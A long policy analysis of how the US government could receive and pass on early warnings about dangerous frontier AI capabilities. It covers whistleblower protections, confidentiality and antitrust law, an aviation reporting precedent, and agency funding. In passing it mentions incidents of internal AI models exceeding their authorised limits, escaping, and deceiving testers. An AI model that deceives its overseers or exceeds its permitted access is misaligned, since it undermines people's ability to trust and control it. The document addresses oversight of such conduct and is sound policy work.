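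Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview came closer to an early warning. The company gave the government access before any wider release. On April 7, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chairman Jerome Powell held an urgent meeting about the model with the heads of major banks, Small Wars Journal reports. Anthropic's finding had reached officials, and then some of the companies that needed to defend themselves, although Anthropic had no legal duty to report it.

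Both companies also had something to gain, and neither had to admit losing control of anything. OpenAI got free help securing a product it was already selling. Anthropic gave up revenue by holding Mythos back, but the announcement advertised how capable its models were.

The cases suggest that companies share information quickly when officials take part in the tests, when a victim already knows, or when the news makes the company look good. None of these conditions applied to the wiki incident, which stayed secret the longest.

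### Three dismissed researchers

Employees can report what their company will not, and several did so in 2026 by talking to reporters. According to CNAS, one OpenAI employee told TIME that related incidents "have been happening for a while". Anonymous comments to the press are a poor warning system because defenders learn of a danger at the same time as attackers and usually don't get the technical detail they need.

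Outside evaluators are another source of information, but they need the company's permission to investigate. OpenAI invited Redwood Research and METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, to examine the Hugging Face attack. Casar complained that the investigators had six days of supervised access and could look only at the period from June 26 to July 13. That excluded the first message boards in May. David Krueger of the University of Montreal told Nolan that such groups have to stay on good terms with a company to keep their access.

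On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

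The three dispute that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said the company had said it objected to the manner of communicating with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that how OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing the messages. A developer has good reason to control what information it shares, since details of an unreleased model could help a thief. METR is also a private organization, so the case is only indirect evidence of how OpenAI would treat an employee who contacted CAISI.

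An employee with an alarming test result would probably be more cautious after October, whichever account is true. If OpenAI is right, three specialists in AI safety misjudged or ignored the limits on talking to an outside evaluator. A recognised government channel would at least have given them one route they knew was permitted. If the researchers are right, the risk to other staff is more obvious.

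### What an agency can do for staff who come forward

An agency could use its existing powers to open a confidential reporting channel for AI company employees. It could publish a list of what employees should report and have technical staff respond. It could also ask companies in the voluntary framework to promise not to punish anyone who uses the channel, and to waive confidentiality agreements for those reports.

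California's SB 53 would make such a desk more useful. It bars developers from retaliating against employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. A safety researcher in San Francisco who reported such a danger to CAISI would therefore have a protection that CAISI could not create. The law doesn't give the same protection to employees who report to a private evaluator, or to most engineers who might happen to find a problem.

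Federal law also protects employees of government contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The protection applies only if they report to someone on a set list, which includes members of Congress, inspectors general and the officials who oversee the contract. But OpenAI's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was an "other transaction", a flexible deal outside the ordinary procurement rules, and it is less clear that the law covers those. The Pentagon could write a ban on retaliation into its next agreement. If the company retaliated anyway, the Pentagon could end the deal, but the employee might have no right to sue.

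While Section 705 remains in force, officials could also order an employee to testify. If the company then sued the employee for breaking a confidentiality agreement, the Defense Production Act's protection for people who comply would probably defeat the lawsuit. The company could still fire the employee. Officials would also have to know whom to question before they could order anyone to testify.

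An agency cannot make a company rehire a whistleblower, or give that person a right to sue, unless an existing law covers the case. Many of these laws protect only reports of illegal conduct. The federal trade secrets law, for example, lets an employee confidentially tell officials about a suspected violation, but a developer breaks no law by training a model that can hack a power station. This gap is a good reason for Congress to pass the stronger protections for AI whistleblowers that Egan and colleagues requested.

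### What data would settle the question

The 2026 record is too small and selective to show how often companies warn the government in time. The table lists only incidents that became public, so it omits dangers that nobody disclosed and warnings that developers gave officials privately. OpenAI appears in six of the eight rows, perhaps because it had more incidents than its rivals, or because it published more and attracted more scrutiny. The table also leaves out worrying test results, which companies can probably keep quiet more easily because there is no victim to complain.

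A better answer would need records from every leading developer, including those that have disclosed nothing. For each serious test result or escape, the records would show when staff first saw it, when managers understood it, when officials heard about it and when the company planned to release the model. Casar asked OpenAI for part of this information, namely how often an internal model had exceeded its authorised limits in the past year and how many of those events the company had disclosed to anyone.

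If Congress renews Section 705, BIS could ask all the leading developers the same questions in a one-off survey like the one in January 2024. If most of the delay came before managers understood the problem, a reporting deadline would achieve little unless companies also had to improve their monitoring. If managers understood the problem and then waited, a deadline would address the delay directly. The European Commission could help by releasing the dates of the reports it has received, which would show whether a binding deadline got the news to it sooner than to Washington.

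## Whether companies' reports can be kept confidential and still reach defenders

A developer that warns the government has to consider who else might read the warning. A thief could learn from it, a regulator could use it in an investigation, and a rival could ask for a copy. But the warning protects people only if hospitals, utilities, laboratories and rival developers learn enough from it to act.

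In *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026), the law firm Morgan Lewis advises developers to check how officials will protect their information, what officials may use it for and how long officials will have access before joining the voluntary framework. The advice is sensible, but officials had still not published the framework in September, so a company outside the August preview had little to check.

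### What each defender needs to know

A coordinator can ease much of the conflict between keeping reports confidential and getting them to defenders by splitting each report, because most defenders don't need the parts a company most wants to protect.

| Defender | What it needs | What the coordinator can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital or water utility | Which systems are at risk, how urgent the threat is, and what to do until a patch exists | The developer, the model and the test results |
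| DNA-synthesis firm | Which kinds of order its screening would miss | The model and most of the design method |
| Government laboratory | Enough detail to repeat the test, or access to the model | Business plans |
| Rival developer | What the model can do and how testers drew it out, so that the rival can test its own models | Architecture, training methods and release dates |

Intelligence agencies already write some reports with a less sensitive version that officials can pass to people without a clearance. Cybersecurity teams use the Traffic Light Protocol to label how widely a message can be shared, from red (only the people in the conversation) to clear (anyone). An AI coordinator could ask each developer for a short summary with the full report, and for consent to share the summary. None of this needs a new law, but it works least well when the recipients are rival developers, because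 they need the details with the most commercial value.

### Public-records requests

The fourth exemption in the Freedom of Information Act covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner normally keeps it private and the government has promised to keep it private. Test results for an unreleased model should qualify easily. An agency can strengthen a company's claim to the exemption by printing a promise of confidentiality on the reporting form.

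Under the Trade Secrets Act, a federal employee who discloses a company's confidential business information without legal authority can lose their job and go to prison for up to a year. A 1987 executive order also generally requires agencies to tell a company before they release such information, which gives the company time to object or sue.

Academics and non-profits have weaker protection. A university researcher's finding about a virus-design tool may not be commercial information, so the fourth exemption might not cover it. Officials could classify the finding if it came under the government's control, but then most hospital and DNA-synthesis staff could not read it.

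The Trade Secrets Act also limits what the coordinator can tell defenders. An official who phoned a water utility with a developer's test results could be committing a crime unless the developer had consented or a law authorised the call. For voluntary reports, getting the developer's consent on the reporting form would solve this. Reports under Section 705 are subject to a stricter rule, which requires a presidential finding before disclosure.

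### Use of a report against the company

The government can still use a report that is kept from the public. In June 2026, officials barred foreigners from two Anthropic models a day after hearing about a test result, and the FTC later demanded safety documents from several developers. A company would reasonably wonder whether its own report might lead to similar action.

An agency can reduce that worry with a no-action letter, in which its staff promise not to recommend enforcement over particular conduct. The FTC, for example, could promise not to treat a prompt report as evidence that the company had deceived its customers. But the letter does not bind other agencies, state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, and the agency can withdraw it. A regulation would be firmer, because courts make an agency follow its own regulations until the agency formally changes them.

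Officials could promise companies protection from penalties for past mistakes, but they should stay free to act on any danger they learn about. If a report shows that a model is about to help someone attack the power grid, the government has to be able to intervene.

### Protected critical-infrastructure information

The best existing protection for cyber reports is probably the Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002, which Congress passed so that companies would tell the government about weaknesses in essential systems. If a company voluntarily sends such information to CISA with a statement claiming protection, the information is exempt from federal and state public-records laws. If the company acted in good faith, neither officials nor private parties can use the submission directly in a civil lawsuit without the company's consent.

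The Act also lets the government warn companies, whole industries or the public about threats, as long as officials protect the source and any proprietary details. This authority is close to what an AI coordinator would need, and the Act has no expiry date.

But the information has to concern the security of critical infrastructure. A report that a model can take over the controls of a water plant should qualify, but a report of a high score on a general hacking test is less certain to. A report on virus design would be hard to fit into this category, even though healthcare counts as critical infrastructure, and a report that a model deceives its testers probably wouldn't qualify. CISA's rules let it declare types of information protected in advance, so it could settle some doubtful cyber cases by publishing a notice.

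The protection covers only voluntary submissions, so a company answering a legal demand would not get it. It also does not cover the underlying facts, which a regulator or plaintiff can still obtain from the company by other means.

### What the 2015 information-sharing law covers

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 covers less information but gives broader protection. It protects companies from lawsuits, including antitrust suits, when they share signs of a cyber threat with the government or one another. The shared information is exempt from public-records requests, and officials generally cannot use it to regulate a company's lawful activities.

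The law applies to "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures. An indicator is information needed to describe or identify things such as a security flaw, a way of exploiting one, or the harm an attack has caused. A capability report often describes instead what a model could do to systems that nobody has attacked yet.

| What a developer reports | Whether the 2015 law is likely to protect it |
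|---|---|
| A flaw that its model found in hospital software | Yes |
| The steps the model took to exploit that flaw | Yes |
| Details of a break-in by the company's own agents | Probably |
| The model can find and exploit such flaws without human help | Doubtful |
| The model can design a virus that passes DNA screening | No |

In the cyber scenario from the 2024 memo, the company could safely share each flaw its model had found. But the more important information, that the model would keep finding flaws, might not be protected.

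Specialists disagree about how much the definition covers. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that the law does not cover the current risks from AI. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, sees some merit in the argument that it already covers relevant research shared between developers. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which companies share threat intelligence, told Roll Call that he could make a good argument for covering much of what AI requires, but he still wants Congress to update the definitions. Until Congress does, a cautious company lawyer would probably not rely on such an argument.

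### Whether the 2015 law outlasts December 11

The law expires on December 11, 2026, the same day as Section 705, unless Congress renews it. It first lapsed at the end of September 2025, and Congress has since extended it through short-term spending bills. In November the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, published a report on AI and cybersecurity in which experts called for a long-term renewal. The GAO did not mention that the law had lapsed twice, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026).

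Few lawmakers oppose the cyber information-sharing law itself. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Homeland Security Committee, is blocking a long renewal. He wants any such renewal to forbid officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that banks, utilities and other industries want the law's protections to run through 2035.

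Another short extension looks more likely than a long one. A bipartisan spending bill introduced in the House on December 8 would extend the law until March 19, 2027 (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*). The prospects for a longer extension should improve after that, because Democrats take over the Senate in January and Maggie Hassan, the senator expected to lead the committee, has co-sponsored a ten-year renewal.

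Daniel has not seen "too much change" in how companies share information under the law's short extensions, but he thinks the uncertainty may have discouraged newcomers. That matters for an early-warning system for AI threats, which would depend on companies and researchers that have never used the law. If the law lapses again, companies can still share information, but they lose its protection from lawsuits, which a president cannot restore by order.

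### Antitrust risk when rivals share

The Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts condemn price-fixing outright, but they weigh the benefits of most other agreements against the harm to competition. They would very likely weigh an exchange of safety test results this way, and would probably allow it. Felstead explains that an agreement to delay new models is riskier because a court could treat it as a plan to restrict output.

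A government coordinator removes much of the first risk. If a developer reports a threat to an agency and the agency warns the developer's rivals, the companies have not made an agreement with one another. They need legal protection mainly when they want to discuss a threat directly or respond to it together.

Companies have been cautious even about talking to each other. Chris Meserole testified that antitrust concerns had kept the Frontier Model Forum's members from discussing how to counter distillation. Just Security adds that in-house lawyers often discourage researchers from calling their counterparts at other companies. Its authors helped develop a bill on the subject, so they have an interest in the problem looking serious, but Meserole's testimony is direct evidence.

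Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more legal room to cooperate than this debate suggests. One existing route is the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. It guarantees the fuller review for qualifying joint research and, if the companies notify the government, limits damages to the actual loss instead of triple that amount. That could suit a planned testing programme, but not an urgent phone call between two researchers about an alarming finding.

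The Justice Department and the FTC could also publish antitrust guidance. In 2014 they announced that antitrust law should not stop companies from legitimately sharing information about cyber threats. They withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and have since asked for comments on a replacement. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked them in May to include clear safe harbours for work on AI safety and cybersecurity. They had issued none for AI by August, according to Just Security.

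A company can ask either agency to review a specific plan, but an answer often takes months, according to Just Security. In March 2020, the two agencies promised to answer requests about pandemic health and safety projects within seven days of receiving the necessary information. They could make the same promise now for requests about AI warnings.

Guidance and review letters don't stop private lawsuits. *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) reports that plaintiffs sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division on September 18, 2026, over an alleged pact to slow AI development. The case concerns a slowdown rather than a warning, but company lawyers will consider it when someone proposes a joint meeting about dangerous models.

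AI companies have also made the politics harder by asking for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow development together. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson doubted their sincerity, and *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. This suspicion is reasonable, since a joint slowdown could protect the leading companies from competition. The concern applies much less to letting one developer warn another that a model has learned to break into water plants.

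The bill that Just Security's contributors worked on would protect both kinds of cooperation. Besides distillation, it covers weapons, serious risks to infrastructure and loss of control over AI. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department before jointly delaying a model.

### Voluntary agreements under section 708

The president can use section 708 of the Defense Production Act to protect companies from private antitrust suits without a new law. The section lets companies make "voluntary agreements" that serve the national defence, and gives them a defence in federal and state antitrust cases, whether civil or criminal. Section 708 does not expire with the rest of the Act.

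The procedure that the U.S. Congress wrote is demanding:

1. The president finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to the national defence or its preparedness programmes.
2. A Senate-confirmed official consults the attorney general and the FTC, and gets the attorney general's approval to approach companies.
3. The official issues rules for making and running such agreements, after public notice.
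4. Companies draft the agreement at meetings that the Justice Department and FTC attend, with a verbatim transcript.
5. The official certifies that the agreement is necessary, and the attorney general finds that nothing less harmful to competition would reasonably do the job.

The agreement lasts five years, and the government can renew it. Officials must actively supervise it. A company that is sued must prove that it stayed within the terms, and its defence fails if it acted in order to break antitrust law.

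Shipping companies have used such agreements for decades to plan how to carry military cargo. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Federal Emergency Management Agency used one to let suppliers of medical equipment coordinate. President Trump delegated the power on March 27, 2020, and the agreement took effect almost five months later, on August 17. On June 11, 2026, he made the required finding for munitions makers. A Pentagon official said the aim was to let suppliers "essentially collude" (Roque, 2026, *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act*).

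An AI agreement under section 708 could list the capabilities that developers may discuss and let them compare test methods. It could also let them delay similar models for a few weeks while hospitals and utilities patch their systems, which makes section 708 the most useful existing power for a joint response. Officials would have to set up the agreement before an emergency, because five months is too long to wait once a dangerous model exists. Once it was in place, companies could share a warning the same day.

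Some developers may still refuse to join because participants have to open their records of the agreement to the Justice Department and the FTC, and the FTC is already investigating some of them. If the rest of the Act lapses, an opponent could argue for a narrower meaning of national defence, because the broad definition, which includes critical infrastructure, is in a section that expires. Section 708 also offers little protection beyond antitrust, and does not shield a company from a customer's negligence suit, for example.

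### Open-meeting rules

The open-meeting rules of the Federal Advisory Committee Act apply to a working group only if it gives officials collective advice. Even then, agencies can close a session that covers classified information or trade secrets, though they must still announce the committee.

The 2024 researchers suggested using the exemption for Homeland Security committees. The department used it in 2006 to create a council where officials and infrastructure companies could talk privately, but abolished the council in March 2025, so companies know that a secretary can end such an arrangement at will. The Director of National Intelligence can also exempt a committee for national security reasons, which may be convenient now that Jay Clayton helps lead the Super Intelligence Force. Activities under an approved section 708 agreement are exempt too. An agency that only receives reports from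 companies one at a time does not need an exemption.

### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

American aviation has spent half a century persuading people to report their own mistakes. On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when they could safely descend. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly avoided crashing. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never received the warning.

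The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) invited pilots to report safety problems in 1975, but many did not trust the agency that could suspend their licences. So the FAA signed an agreement with NASA, which had aviation expertise and no power to punish pilots. NASA began receiving reports in April 1976, and neither agency needed a new statute to set up the arrangement.

Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send reports to NASA. Its analysts can call the reporter with questions before they remove names and other identifying details. They alert the FAA or others who can fix an urgent hazard, and put many of the anonymous reports in a public database.

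An FAA regulation bars the agency from using the reports in enforcement, except for information about accidents and crimes, which the programme excludes. If the FAA discovers a violation some other way, it still records the violation but waives the penalty if the person reported it to NASA within ten days, did not break the rule deliberately, and has had no violation in the previous five years.

NASA has received more than two million reports, including around 100,000 a year recently, and is not known to have revealed a reporter's identity. This record is strong evidence that people will report to a neutral office that keeps its promises, but it does not measure how many accidents the system has prevented or how often pilots stay silent.

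An agency could copy several features for AI under existing law:

- an office with no power to punish developers as the recipient
- a short deadline for reporting, with a dated receipt
- a regulation that limits the use of reports in enforcement
- anonymous alerts to the people who can fix the problem

BIS would be a poor choice to receive companies' reports because it can require export licences, as Anthropic's experience showed. CAISI has no such power, but it belongs to the same department. An Energy Department laboratory would be more independent and already employs people with security clearances. MITRE is another candidate, since it runs a separate programme for the FAA in which competing airlines pool their flight data. That programme is in some ways the closer precedent, because the information comes from companies.

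Waiving penalties would attract fewer reports in AI than in aviation, where a pilot may keep a licence by filing a report. A developer with a dangerous test result has usually broken no federal rule and so faces no federal penalty. California and New York can fine developers for reporting incidents late, but a federal agency cannot waive those fines.

Anonymity would also be harder to preserve. Nobody can pick out one pilot among 100,000 reports, but only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, so an expert might guess the source of a warning from the capability alone. A coordinator could hide the source better by waiting to combine several reports, but the delay would leave defenders less time to act.

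## Whether a system built by executive action has the staff, money and permanence it needs

The office that receives developers' reports will need staff who can understand them, and money to keep paying those staff after the president who set it up has left. A president can assign the work in a day, but any new money has to come from Congress.

In Executive Order 14409, the White House gave several agencies new duties "subject to the availability of appropriations", which means they have to do the work with the resources they already have. The Congressional Research Service noted in July that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the AI cybersecurity clearinghouse in fiscal 2027, which began on October 1, 2026.

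### What an agency may spend

Federal law lets an agency spend an appropriation only on the purposes for which Congress provided the money. BIS could probably use its existing budget for a desk that receives AI reports, because it already studies technologies that matter to national security. It could not use the same money to replace a hospital's outdated computers after a warning.

The Antideficiency Act also forbids officials to commit more money than Congress has provided, or to commit money before Congress provides it. The Act generally bars them from accepting unpaid work except in emergencies that threaten life or property, so an agency usually could not let a retired virologist read reports for free.

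Help from companies raises a similar problem, because an agency cannot supplement its budget with outside money or services unless a statute allows it. One statute lets government laboratories accept staff, equipment and funds from a company under a cooperative research agreement. CAISI could use such an agreement to accept the staff and computing power Anthropic promised in June, but Anthropic would then be supplying some of the resources for its own examination.

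Congress has been especially wary of bodies that presidents create alone. In 1941 Franklin Roosevelt set up a committee against racial discrimination in defence industries by executive order. Senator Richard Russell of Georgia, who opposed the committee, won a rule in 1944 restricting how such bodies are funded. The rule, which still applies, bars a new agency from paying its expenses from general funds after a year unless Congress has specifically authorised or funded it. The committee closed in 1946 after Congress cut off its money. Annual spending acts also forbid agencies to pool their money for an interagency board or council unless a statute approves that funding.

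These rules are a strong reason to put the warning system's coordinator inside an existing agency. Working groups like those in the 2024 design can still meet, as long as each agency pays for its own people.

### Finding money and people in existing budgets

Agencies have several ways to find staff and money for new work without asking Congress for a new appropriation.

| Method | What it allows | Main limit |
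|---|---|---|
| Reprogramming | Moving money between activities in the same account | The appropriations committees usually expect advance notice |
| Transfer | Moving money from one account to another | A statute has to allow it |
| Staff detail | Lending an employee to another agency | The borrower normally has to repay the salary |
| Interagency agreement | Paying another agency for a service, such as testing a model | The paying agency needs money for that purpose |
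| Direct-hire authority | Recruiting faster where qualified people are scarce | It brings no money and does not raise pay limits |

An agency can move only small sums without notifying Congress. The Commerce Department's annual spending acts have required it to give congressional committees 15 days' notice before starting a new programme or adding more than $500,000 to an existing one. Egan and colleagues estimate that an AI specialist at CAISI costs about $342,000 a year, including benefits and overheads, so moving enough money to hire two would probably require notice.

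Agencies formally need only give notice, not get permission, but few want to anger the committees that write their next budget. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education* for fiscal 2027, for example, calls for a detailed justification of every proposed increase and reduction, and an operating plan within 45 days of the bill becoming law. The health department, which would lead on biological weapons under the 2024 design, would have to explain any money it moved to that work.

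In July 2024 CAISI's predecessor won $10 million from the Technology Modernization Fund, which helps agencies update their computer systems and usually requires them to repay awards within five years. By November 2025 NIST had received almost 60 percent of the money, and 20 percent had already been repaid, according to Egan and colleagues, who could not tell which account the repayments came from. An award like this can buy equipment, but it is a poor way to pay permanent staff.

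BIS has more room in its budget. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* proposes $414.2 million for it, and the $8 million coordinating office from the 2024 design would take less than 2 percent of that. Developers would be wary of reporting to BIS itself, so the bureau could pay an Energy Department laboratory to run the desk under an interagency agreement that kept the raw reports away from BIS's licensing staff.

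Stopgap budgets make such a system harder to build. The law that funds the government until December 11 holds most programmes at fiscal 2026 levels. According to *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11* (Smith, 2026), it also bars agencies from starting, resuming or continuing any project that had no appropriation that year. CAISI could probably begin taking reports under that law, because Congress funded its work with developers in 2026, but a separate coordinating office with its own budget would have to wait. CAISI's share for the 72 days of the stopgap is about $2 million.

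If funding stopped altogether, most staff would have to stop work unless they were protecting life or property from an imminent threat. To keep warnings moving, a president would need to decide in advance which reporting staff qualified for that exception. During the 2025 shutdown, CISA planned to keep only about a third of its employees at work.

### CAISI's budget and workload

CAISI is still a very small office in late 2026. The America First Policy Institute, a Trump-aligned think tank, counted about 30 staff in the spring and called the centre "chronically underfunded", according to Federal News Network's *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order*. CAISI had received less money than similar centres in Canada and Singapore. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, and Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes a June bill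 that would double that.

| Plan for CAISI | Annual budget | What the money would cover |
|---|---|---|
| Congress, fiscal 2026 | Up to $10 million | The present centre |
| House Science Committee bill, 2026 | $20 million | The centre, made permanent by statute |
| America First Policy Institute, 2026 | $50–100 million | A better-funded centre |
| Egan and colleagues, 2025 | $59.2 million | 100 staff, $5 million of computing, and $20 million for contracts, grants, events and travel |
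| Federation of American Scientists, 2025 | Up to $155 million, plus $155–275 million to set up | Larger tests in secure computing facilities, and emergency assessments for the president |

At $342,000 a person, $10 million pays for 29 people and leaves nothing for computers. The coordinating office the 2024 researchers wanted would take four-fifths of that $10 million. CAISI could run a small reporting desk by moving a few people from testing, but it would then do fewer tests.

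Representative Jay Obernolte called the $20 million that his own bill would authorise for CAISI "insufficient". He offered an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much CAISI would need. He also withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's cap on the number of specially qualified technical experts CAISI could hire.

CAISI has done a good deal with what it has. By early May it had completed 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and had added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to its testing agreements. But its work is growing much faster than its budget. Two senators, one from each party, wrote in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*, published on October 13, that companies and researchers were examining tens of thousands of incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models. The 2024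 researchers had planned for at most 1,000 reports a year. Most of those incidents are probably minor, but someone has to check. The senators asked the administration to give CAISI the budget and technical expertise it needs.

CAISI has also had trouble keeping a leader. Officials hired a director in April and fired him within days. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. The post still had no permanent holder in November, when ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the centre had recently been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. By then CAISI had stopped publishing its research, and two former officials said the White House had asked the centre's staff to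 report informally to a White House office.

Closer contact with the White House could help an early-warning system by getting alarming test results to someone with the authority to act. Some people also expect this closer contact to bring CAISI more money. Critics worry that officials could soften or withhold findings that embarrass the industry. Developers and hospitals would have more reason to trust CAISI's warnings if CAISI resumed publishing results.

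### CISA and the NSA

Cuts have hit CISA harder than any other agency with a large part in the system. The administration has shrunk CISA's workforce by about a third and pushed out almost every senior career official, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). As of June, the Senate had not confirmed anyone to lead the agency during Trump's second term, and his latest budget proposal would cut another $700 million. Congress can reject that cut, but the proposal makes taking a job at CISA risky for a specialist.

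In the same month, Trump gave CISA more to do, including helping rural hospitals and local utilities obtain better tools. These defenders are the least able to act on a warning without help, so a staff shortage at CISA would weaken the system even if every developer reported on time.

The NSA's budget and staffing are secret. The Brennan Center found that the administration had largely spared the agency from steep cuts, though a political purge removed its leaders in 2025. The NSA probably has better computing and more cyber specialists than CAISI, but it could be excellent at testing models and still have few contacts at local water utilities. Similarly, the Brennan Center says the Treasury knows the threats to banks but lacks the expertise to lead a government-wide effort on AI.

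Executive Order 14409 tries to ease the shortage by expanding the recruitment and placement of cybersecurity specialists through the US Tech Force, a federal hiring programme. Faster hiring will help a little, but leading AI companies pay far more than the $190,000 salary that Egan and colleagues used in their cost estimates. That salary is just under the 2025 maximum on the main federal pay scale. People who take the job for reasons other than pay would want to know that it will still exist in two years.

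### Bodies that survived and bodies that did not

Some systems started by executive action have lasted for decades. In May 1998 President Bill Clinton signed a directive on protecting critical infrastructure that encouraged companies to set up centres for sharing information about threats. Banks opened theirs in 1999, and electricity companies, water utilities and others followed. President George W. Bush replaced the directive in 2003, but the centres continued because their members ran them and paid for most of them.

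The centres that relied on federal money fared worse. CISA stopped funding the one for election offices in early 2025, and it closed. Later that year the agency ended its support for a larger centre for state and local governments, which survived by charging its members. This is fairly good evidence that the source of funding mattered, since the centres did similar work under the same administration.

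Clinton's directive also gave a warning centre at the FBI a larger role. In 2001 the GAO found that most of the centre's warnings concerned attacks already under way, and that it had only about half the analysts it needed. Two years later Congress moved the centre's work into the new Department of Homeland Security. A similar shortage of analysts would also delay an AI coordinator's warnings, whether the coordinator was created by statute or by executive action.

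The Cyber Safety Review Board lasted a much shorter time. President Biden ordered it created in 2021 to investigate serious cyber incidents and publish the lessons. Up to 20 officials and company experts served on it part-time. In April 2024 it blamed a "cascade" of avoidable errors at Microsoft for a break-in that had let Chinese hackers read US government emails.

The board completed only three major investigations. Egan and colleagues write that companies became reluctant to help with its inquiry into Chinese intrusions at telephone companies, and the board had no power to compel them. The Trump administration dismissed the board's members in early 2025, before they had finished that inquiry. A senior Homeland Security official said the board was "going in the wrong direction" and that the department would revive it at the right time.

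Unlike the industry centres, the board depended on the department for its members and money, and few companies had reason to defend a body that might publicly blame them. CAISI falls between the industry centres and the board. It survived the revocation of Executive Order 14110 with a new name and a narrower mission, partly because Congress had set aside money for it and partly because companies found it useful. OpenAI has since urged policymakers to give it more support.

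These cases are few and were not chosen at random, but they suggest that an executive body lasts longer when people outside the White House would miss it. A president could therefore let infrastructure operators help run the part of the system that distributes warnings, and put promises to companies in regulations, which a successor can repeal only through a formal process. The board's history also suggests that the office receiving reports should not be the one that publicly assigns blame.

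Responsibility for a body can also keep changing hands while the body formally exists. David Sacks left his post as White House AI adviser in March 2026, and by May Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was coordinating the response to Mythos. He shared the work with two cabinet secretaries in August. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton took over in October. Developers with urgent news therefore need a phone number that stays the same through such changes.

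### Britain's institute without a statute

Britain's AI Security Institute shows how much a body can do without a law establishing it. Ministers created it in 2023 under a Conservative government, and Labour kept it after winning the 2024 election. It tests unreleased models by agreement with the same American developers that work with CAISI. According to ABC News, CAISI's $10 million is about one-eighth of the British institute's annual budget, which would put that budget at roughly $80 million.

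The comparison supports the view that money and expert staff matter more than legal form. But a British government normally controls a majority in the House of Commons and can expect to pass its budget. An American president has to persuade Congress, which the other party may control, as it will from January 2027. Trump could copy the institute's structure by executive order, but he would need Congress to fund it.

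### Statutes that lapse or go unfunded

Supporters of executive action can fairly reply that a statute does not guarantee permanence either. The Defense Production Act and the 2015 information-sharing law both lapsed in 2025. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise it on science, then stopped funding the office in 1995. The office closed, although Congress never repealed the law that created it.

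A president can also disable a statutory body. Congress set up the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board to review counterterrorism programmes, many of them classified. In January 2025 Trump removed its three Democratic members, which left it with too few members to do most of its work.

A statute makes a system harder to end, though it is weaker protection than its supporters sometimes imply. Congress had to vote publicly on a spending bill to close the technology office, whereas the administration could dismiss the Cyber Safety Review Board's members with a letter. A law without an expiry date also keeps a duty to report in force under a president who dislikes it, although that president may enforce it weakly. For the next year or two, CAISI's budget will probably matter more to early warning than whether a statute mentions CAISI.

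### Who can check a classified process

Even a permanent system would be of little use if it worked badly and nobody outside could tell. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises Executive Order 14409 for letting the NSA director both set the standard for covered frontier models and decide which models meet it. The paper's author, Mingyan Liu, recommends that the Pentagon use federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities, as outside assessors, while the agencies keep the final decision. NIST would publish criteria for choosing trusted partners.

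Both changes look possible without a new law. The assessors could catch technical mistakes, such as a test that misses an obvious kind of attack. They would be less likely to challenge a political decision, because the Pentagon pays them too.

Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside agencies, can read classified records. But each covers one agency or department, while the early-warning system involves several. Trump also weakened their independence in January 2025 by dismissing about 17 of them without the 30 days' notice to Congress that the law requires. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

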